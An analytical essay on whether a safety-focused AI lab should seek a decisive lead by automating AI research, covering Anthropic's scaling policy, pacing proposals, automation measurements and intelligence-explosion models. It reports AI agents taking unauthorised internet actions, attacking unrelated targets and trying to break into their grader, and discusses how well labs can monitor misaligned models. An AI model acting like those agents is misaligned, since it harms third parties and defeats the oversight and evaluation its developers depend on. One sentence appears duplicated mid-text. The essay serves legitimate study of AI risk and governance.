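# Should a safety-focused lab seek a decisive lead by automating AI research?

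## What Anthropic has said and done about leading

Anthropic is an American company that develops large AI models and sells them under the name Claude. Dario Amodei, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other OpenAI colleagues. He first described it as mainly a safety research company, though he already saw commercial uses for the work, according to VentureBeat's *As Anthropic seeks billions to take on OpenAI, industrial capture is nigh*, published two years later. Anthropic is now one of a handful of companies, or labs, that train frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. It builds these models even though it regards them as potentially among the most dangerous technologies in history. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, the company calls this "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to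 have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

The bet has become harder to assess because Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to build Claude. In automated AI research, AI systems write the code and choose and run the experiments that improve later AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that Claude already writes most of the company's code and matches skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, while people remain much better at choosing which problems to work on. Better models speed up the research that produces still better models. No lab has yet reached the far end of this process, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and trains its own successors without human intervention.

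This loop could enlarge a small lead. Suppose two labs have equal chips and talent, one is three months ahead, and models make research four times as fast once they reach some level of capability. The follower still reaches that level three months after the leader, but three months at the new speed produce as much progress as a year at the old one, so the gap between what the two labs' systems can do has grown fourfold. For the gap in time to widen as well, the leader needs some further advantage, such as more chips bought with revenue from its better model. Bottlenecks limit the speedup. Favaro and Clark cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up cap its overall pace. At Anthropic, human review of code became such a cap once Claude was producing more code.

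People in this debate use "lead" to mean three things. A commercial lead is a margin in products, customers or revenue, and rivals can win it back. A coalition's lead belongs to a country or an alliance. In a 2025 statement on American AI policy, Amodei wrote of ensuring that America "advances and secures its lead", and he has elsewhere proposed that an "entente" of democracies seek such a lead. A decisive lead is an advantage so large that rivals cannot catch up or resist the leader's choices. Anthropic has pursued a commercial lead and argued for a coalition's lead. It has never announced a plan to win a decisive lead for itself, though one early document comes close to predicting that someone would.

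### The 2023 fundraising deck

In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Anthropic investor deck. Anthropic wanted to build a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day, and expected to spend a billion dollars on it over eighteen months. It told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would then be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". VentureBeat's story the next day focused on Anthropic's plans to raise up to $5 billion within two years and enter more than a dozen industries.

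That sentence is weak evidence that Anthropic intended to seek a decisive lead. The deck was a sales document, and founders asking for a billion dollars have every reason to tell investors that the winners will be hard to dislodge. The sentence also refers to "companies", in the plural, and could describe a durable commercial lead as well as a decisive one. TechCrunch quoted nothing about what a leader would do with its position.

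The deck shows that two years after the founding, Anthropic's leadership was raising money on the premise that labs that fell behind might at some point become unable to catch up, and that it was better to be among the leaders by then. By Amodei's own account in late 2026, the leading American labs were still rarely more than a few months apart. The fundraising premise was hard to reconcile with what several people close to the company thought they had heard.

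### The dispute over a promise

Anthropic was cautious early on. It had a working Claude in 2022 and chose not to release it, a decision Futurism describes as central to the company's image. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it generally kept its capabilities research to itself because it did not want to speed up progress.

Some people took this for a policy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood from Amodei that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, then recalled hearing something similar in a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. As Gwern remembered it, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, release only second-best ones, and wait for somebody else to move before catching up. The first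 two public Claude models fit that description, since Claude 2 was plainly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised the largest version as ahead of competitors on standard benchmarks. This did not fit the recollections, which people shared in the argument that followed. One participant held that the launch had barely advanced the frontier, if at all. Others answered that what mattered was whether Anthropic had let investors and supporters believe it had made a commitment that it did not consider binding.

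Staff replied that the company had never committed to staying off the frontier. One researcher, who had studied its strategy before joining, recalled a vaguer plan to think carefully about each release and to advance capabilities where safety work called for it. According to a critic's later account of a conversation with other employees, they conceded that staying off the frontier might have been a working priority for a time, but said it was never a promise.

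On the narrow question, the staff have the stronger case. Moskovitz and Gwern both relied on what Amodei had told them in conversation, and neither pointed to a document. Anthropic's written commitments of the period, first issued in September 2023, tied training and release to safeguards and included nothing about the company's rank among its rivals. But Moskovitz and Gwern did come away from talking to Amodei with the same belief. Gwern spoke up only after Moskovitz had, which weakens the corroboration somewhat, but the detail about second-best models is too specific to be mere repetition. Most likely, Amodei voiced a real intention in 2022 that gave way once ChatGPT had turned the field into an open race. Reported intentions are therefore a weaker guide to what Anthropic would do with a large lead than the written policy, including the terms on which the company can rewrite it.

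### From a pledge to stop to a conditional delay

That policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In its earlier version, recorded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. This commitment did not depend on what other labs did.

In December 2025 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told The Guardian that letting AI systems train their own successors was the "ultimate risk", and expected humanity to face that decision between 2027 and 2030. Less than three months later Anthropic gave up its pledge about when it would stop training models, and Kaplan defended the change. Kaplan told TIME, in remarks that Futurism reprinted, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments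 made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, gives the full argument. It starts from the premise that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one careful lab pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful labs set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. The world may end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. So it split the policy into measures that it will take whatever others do and stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

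Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and wrote *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in a personal capacity, replied that the pledge had never been as binding as people thought. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. This is accurate, but it also means that Anthropic could loosen the new policy in response to competition.

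One clause in an appendix covers the case in which Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The threshold for such a model is based on automated AI research. In the February version, the model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in that case until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has "a significant lead".

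Anthropic has written that it would use a big lead created by automated research to be more cautious, which is nearly the opposite of pressing on until nobody can catch up. The commitment leaves room for interpretation, though, because Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence about competitors is clear, and competitors hide their best models. The commitment also lapses as the lead shrinks, so it is strongest when Anthropic has the least to lose by waiting and no longer applies when a rival is close behind.

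Anthropic kept the lead clause in later revisions. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. The same version narrowed the trigger. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace of progress stayed level because other sources of progress were declining. The narrower trigger is meant to catch the onset of runaway acceleration, but it also means that a lab could hand over much of its research to AI and still have no obligation under the lead clause.

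Favaro and Clark applied the same reasoning to pauses in general. They would welcome an effective slowdown, and they expect that Anthropic would slow or stop if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. This would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the rest. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Checking is the hard part because a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo. Anyone who carried on in secret "could inherit the lead". Favaro and Clark write that a lab could pause alone immediately, but that this would only change who the front-runner is, without starting the wider deliberation that is missing.

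The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the runner-up would keep going at the same speed. Labs copy one another's products and methods, and they raise money by pointing to the leader. If a leading lab speeds up the labs behind it, its stopping should slow them a little. Favaro and Clark write that a lone pause accomplishes "much less" than a joint one. That is surely right, and it is a considerably weaker claim than Kaplan's, which is that a lone pause would help no one.

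### The turn to pacing in autumn 2026

In early September 2026, Anthropic temporarily halted part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, after AI agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet. This was some of what Anthropic had earlier called pointless to do alone. OpenAI had already stopped some of its training, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

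Within days, Amodei (2026) published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that an equally misaligned swarm with the abilities he expected in six to twelve months could take over much of the internet.

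He said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for anybody to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones, so the extra time would have been wasted. Current models do show how alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend) fails, and he thought even one or two more years of study could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: give outside evaluators employee-like access inside each lab, coordinate among companies in democracies, and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He wanted everyone to move together on the other two, and he noted that coordinated pacing would let the labs slow down without losing commercial advantage or America's lead.

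The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated 30 November, went further. It outlined a federal law with risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, powers to pace the frontier and, most relevant here, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that full recursive self-improvement would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). On paper, that rules out the fastest route to a decisive lead for any company, including Anthropic. The speed limit he proposed is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that period, a lab could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

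Anthropic then announced several restraints on itself, and some news reports ran them together. They are separate measures:

- It put off the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The purpose was to secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the paragraph, in which Amodei denies that any incident or suspected incident lay behind the delay.
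- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it had earlier restricted its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes both statements.
- It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei presents this as an experiment and a small first step.
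- It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a field where American rivals are seldom more than a few months apart and Chinese models are seldom more than six to twelve months behind. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now use the chips for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. That is consistent with the announcement, since the delay covers pretraining and other research continues. Lifland, whose group forecasts AI progress, expects the delay to matter less than the 14-day wait would if Anthropic kept to that wait throughout. Investors were untroubled. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares,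 which had been on the market for less than two weeks, rose about 7 per cent. I think Anthropic is unlikely to have faked the transfer of staff, because it is expensive and more than a hundred people would know.

 The transfer of staff is the hardest of the four to fake, since it is expensive and more than a hundred people would know.

In his essay, Amodei writes as though good choices in the US could make the risk very small. Lifland's deeper objection is that this would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows. He therefore favors stopping AI research and development as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

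### Two races at once

All this rests on an idea Amodei calls the race to the top. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it, and people choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. In the second essay, he distinguishes the race to the top from "rushing to build safe AI" before others can build the unsafe kind.

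The denial was needed because even friendly readers describe Anthropic's strategy that way. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a defender of the training delay said Anthropic aims to develop AI safely before someone else develops it unsafely. Taken literally, the denial rules out the main motive that a safety-focused lab could have for seeking a decisive lead.

Amodei concedes "a real tension" in the race to the top. It works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A footnote adds that the method still works for a company that is behind, but less powerfully. Amodei says that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly and has several times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

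Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, draws on this concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also run a "race to the top" on standards, and that it therefore draws its rivals into both races. This might be justified if the standards were high enough, but Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's own "woefully inadequate". On this view the race to superintelligence is unjustified, and it is also unnecessary if a lab in second or joint first place can raise standards too.

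Mowshowitz overstates what Amodei admitted, which was that leading speeds up the field, not that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence. But the objection still stands, because it depends on how much influence over other labs Anthropic would lose by dropping to second place and how much faster the whole field moves because Anthropic is in first, and Amodei measures neither. Amodei's evidence on influence is his experience of recruiting, which is first-hand and believable but concerns practices that rivals could adopt without falling behind. A harder test is whether rivals would also copy a practice that delays them by months, and the 14-day wait is Anthropic's first measure on automated research to test this.

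## Measurements of how much AI research AI now does

How far a 14-day wait sets Anthropic back depends on how much research its newest model would have done in that time. Most of the evidence on this comes from inside the company, and Claude itself graded much of it.

### The figures from inside Anthropic

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software, up from a few per cent before the launch of Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025. Anthropic measured this by tracing merged lines back to Claude, and considers the figure conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and other software generated part of the rest. By September the share had passed 90 per cent, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

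Output per person has risen even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and according to the filing, the third-quarter figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic called even the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspected this was also too high.

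Such polls are weak evidence. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, examined an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found the sample too small and the questions too coarse. METR (2026) also pointed out in May that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Controlled trials, in which developers do some tasks with AI and some without, would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. In February METR (2026) reported that 30 to 50 per cent of the developers in its trial were withholding tasks they did not want to do without AI.

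Two of Anthropic's tests measure research more directly. In one, the company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so this result does not mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times faster. But every model started from the same code, so the rise from 3 to 52 is a fair measure of improvement at this kind of task.

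The other test measures judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions at which the researcher had taken a detour. It gave Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, the models won only about 20 per cent.

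The 64 per cent is easy to misread because that sample included only decisions where the researcher was known to have made a mistake. If every decision in a session resembled one sample or the other, Claude would beat the researcher more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researcher's decisions were mistakes. Claude would be useful as a second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, but these results do not support putting it in charge.

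In September Anthropic tried to measure the whole research process. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude rated how automated it was on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. In August Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

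An increase from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is too large to be the result of lenient grading, provided the grader was equally lenient both times. The percentages themselves are less certain, because one Claude model was rating another's account of what Claude does.

### Why 45 times the code is not 45 times the progress

Some of the extra code is worth less than the old code. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value, because people with AI tools take on jobs that AI does quickly but that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, Anthropic reports that in April Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software error. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years, which no one would have spent on it. The human review bottleneck also limits how much of the extra code Anthropic can use.

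In a note that METR (2026) published in July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa worked out what the eightfold figure would imply if each line of code were as good as before. In one standard economic model, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding still does, and produces eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else. Total output then rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. In a stricter model, every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, a researcher's output, and with it the amount of code, could then at most double, so an eightfold rise could happen only if much of the new code was surplus. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

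Researchers who get more done still have to wait for experiments, which run on a limited stock of chips. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that, at an earlier stage of automation, engineers working 1.6 times as fast speed up AI progress as a whole by only 15 to 20 per cent. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour in AI research, and better algorithms depend on computing power for experiments as well as labour. Better algorithms, in turn, account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress.

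The best available check measures how fast the models themselves improve, rather than the inputs to research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

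The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Even so, a figure near two is much better supported than any estimate derived from lines of code.

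The speedup is also close to the threshold in the lead clause of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is two years of progress in one. The company's public risk report in August called the speedup from AI significant but put it below twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version gave a central estimate just under two, Anthropic thought a true figure above two was plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but said they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic must decide for itself whether the speedup has reached two, and with estimates this close it has a lot of room to decide in its own favour.

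### Choosing experiments, and the role of computing power

If chips are the constraint, the valuable skill is getting more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from coding. Its eight open-ended research tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code. Each run gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task serves as the baseline.

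Each model's score, or multiplier, is the computing time an expert needed to reach a result divided by the computing time the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is two. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

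In the same runs, the quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, doubled only about every fifteen months, and the rate has not increased. So the newest models reach the best expert's final result much sooner, but how far they surpass it is still improving at the old rate. The tasks also have quick feedback and clear scores, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems in advance.

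AI systems do worse when they also have to find the problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals written by AI agents with what human researchers in the same areas went on to do. The agents often found the right general direction but were much less successful at turning it into a concrete approach, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not make up the difference. The test penalises agents for good ideas that people did not pursue, so it probably understates their ability. The result still fits Anthropic's finding that people's largest remaining advantage is in deciding what to work on.

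Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) explains why efficient experiments matter so much. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven the recent growth in capabilities more than larger training runs have. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than outsiders had typically estimated. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab can train the final model with relatively little computing power only after running a great many experiments to learn how.

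A lab that wants a lasting lead could use automated research to speed up algorithmic gains, and possibly compound them, without new chips. But these gains also reduce the compute that rivals need to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) considers only the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, and estimates a yearly factor of 16 to 60. On either estimate, a follower that can find or copy the methods can match the leader's year-old model with a fraction of the compute originally used to train it.

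### Does automated alignment research justify the rest?

A safety-focused lab might want automated researchers to work on alignment. In April 2026 Anthropic published what it calls the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong model's performance can range from that of its weak supervisor to what it would reach if trained on the correct answers, and researchers score a method by how much of this gap it recovers.

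Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours between them, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people, but at around $22 an hour a lab could afford many more agent hours. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

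This supports a reasonable case for automation. If AI is going to speed up capabilities research anyway, safety research done by people alone will fall behind, and agents are a cheap way to keep up. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) accept that automated safety research might become necessary for this reason. The obstacle, they say, is that much safety research has no score to aim at, because it involves forecasting the behaviour of systems that do not exist yet, or working out whether a model believes what it tells people. They asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance and an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers.

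Capabilities research has many scores to optimize, from benchmark results to the speed of training code. Automating all research will therefore tend to speed up capabilities more than safety, unless the lab deliberately holds capabilities research back. The April experiment supports giving agents well-defined alignment problems, which a lab can do with models it already has, but it doesn't support letting them build the next model. Anthropic's 14-day wait already separates the two kinds of research by barring a new model from capabilities research but not from safety work.

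Stronger models may also be better judges of safety research, which is an argument for going faster, but the lab would have to build them first and would need some other way of knowing that they were safe. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examines how well Anthropic can currently know whether its models are safe. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

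A lab that races ahead with automated research is removing the limit that METR's reassurance depends on. People also do only a small part of the remaining oversight. According to IT之家, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for a closer look, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the automated labour is going to safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but according to Bot Mutiny, the company dropped that check midway through.

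### How large is the lead?

Amodei estimates that the gaps are usually a few months at most among American labs and a year at most with China. The public rankings are consistent with this. On 6 October 2026, an independent index in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 68.9 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 second with 67.0 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra third with 63.1. The best Chinese model, from Xiaomi, scored 55.2.

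First place then changed hands within weeks. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in its index while Google was still restricting the model to selected users (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Three weeks later, the tester ranked Google's latest model third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

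Anthropic's rivals are also automating their research. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set goals of building an intern-level automated research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first date has passed. If an intern is someone who can carry out a well-specified experiment under supervision, Claude was already doing that work by June, and OpenAI's models, which compete with Claude for first place, very likely can too. The second goal is fifteen months away and much harder, because it would require AI to choose which problems to work on, and AI is still weak at that.

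This evidence counts against the 2023 deck's forecast that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. No single company has such a lead. The forecast is somewhat more accurate for a group, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the top places and the others trail. But the "subsequent cycles" in which nobody was supposed to catch up have barely begun, and competitors could close a gap of eight or fourteen points on a benchmark.

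Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. Two chief scientists recently included some of these when they published their companies' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, included an unreleased OpenAI model from November and acknowledged that the data would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's curve, which ends in three unreleased models from August, September and November. The last scores well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's combined measure of capabilities, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

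The two curves cannot show which lab is ahead. As Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), labs divide text into units differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns in the later stages of training. Anthropic's pause on general releases will make the rankings even less informative, because its best public model may now fall further behind its best private one. If one lab began to pull ahead through automated research, its rivals and the public might not learn of it for months.

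## Models of self-accelerating research and of races

Whether one lab could gain a decisive lead by automating AI research depends on how progress changes once AI does most of the work. Each advance might speed up the next, so that progress keeps accelerating, or progress might speed up once and then slow down as good ideas get harder to find. Nobody has observed full automation, so the evidence consists of economic models fitted to past data and a few scenarios.

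### The condition for an explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, automated researchers improve algorithms faster and faster without additional chips. Better algorithms let a lab run more or better AI researchers on the same chips. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work.

Economists express the balance as a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the lab does twice as much research per month. If r is 1, the next doubling also needs twice as much research, so it takes as long as the last one. Doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before.

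If the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, the next takes about 4.9 months with r = 1.4 and about 8.1 months with r = 0.7. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, would take under two and a half years with r = 1.4 and about 27 years with r = 0.7. Taken literally, r = 1.4 implies infinite efficiency within three years, so the formula must break down before then.

Much of the debate builds on two studies from Forethought, a research organisation. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argued from past rates of algorithmic progress that the feedback from automating AI research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guessed that an explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI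 progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares published values of r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden give a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Other researchers' central estimates run from 0.83, for computer chess, to 1.89, for language models. The ranges are wide because nobody knows either growth rate very well. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which puts r at 1. If algorithms instead improved tenfold a year, which is one estimate they cite, r would be about 2.1.

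Tadepalli objects to models that treat researchers as interchangeable, because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, an explosion requires AI to become more efficient fast enough at the research tasks it already does, and to take over new tasks fast enough that the remaining human work does not become a bottleneck. The return on each kind of progress must exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for taking over tasks, so efficiency is the more likely constraint.

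When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, 49 per cent of 200,000 runs produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns that the data are too noisy to treat this figure as a probability. The central estimate is close to the threshold for an explosion, and reducing the return on efficiency by about 6 per cent would prevent one.

Cunningham and colleagues instead use present-day evidence to ask how much more research a lab gets done when its models gain one point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. By their calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each point raised research productivity by 15 per cent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points after February 2025, so the fourfold gain in output that its staff reported amounts to no more than about 9 per cent per point. But recent points may raise productivity more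 than early ones did, and they think the feedback is getting stronger. AI could therefore have nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR estimates, without the acceleration having become self-sustaining.

### The dispute over chips

If research requires thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments on. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so it cannot show whether this bottleneck would occur. Eth and Davidson accept that training runs take months and that experiments are expensive, but they point out that better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past and could continue to do so.

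Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labs can replace chips with thinking. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate an elasticity of substitution, which measures how much the mix of chips and staff changes as computing becomes cheaper relative to wages. If it is above 1, a lab can make up for scarce chips with more thinking, and an explosion depends on whether r exceeds 1. If it is below 1, chips limit useful research effort, and an explosion is possible only if a fixed number of human researchers could also have produced one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

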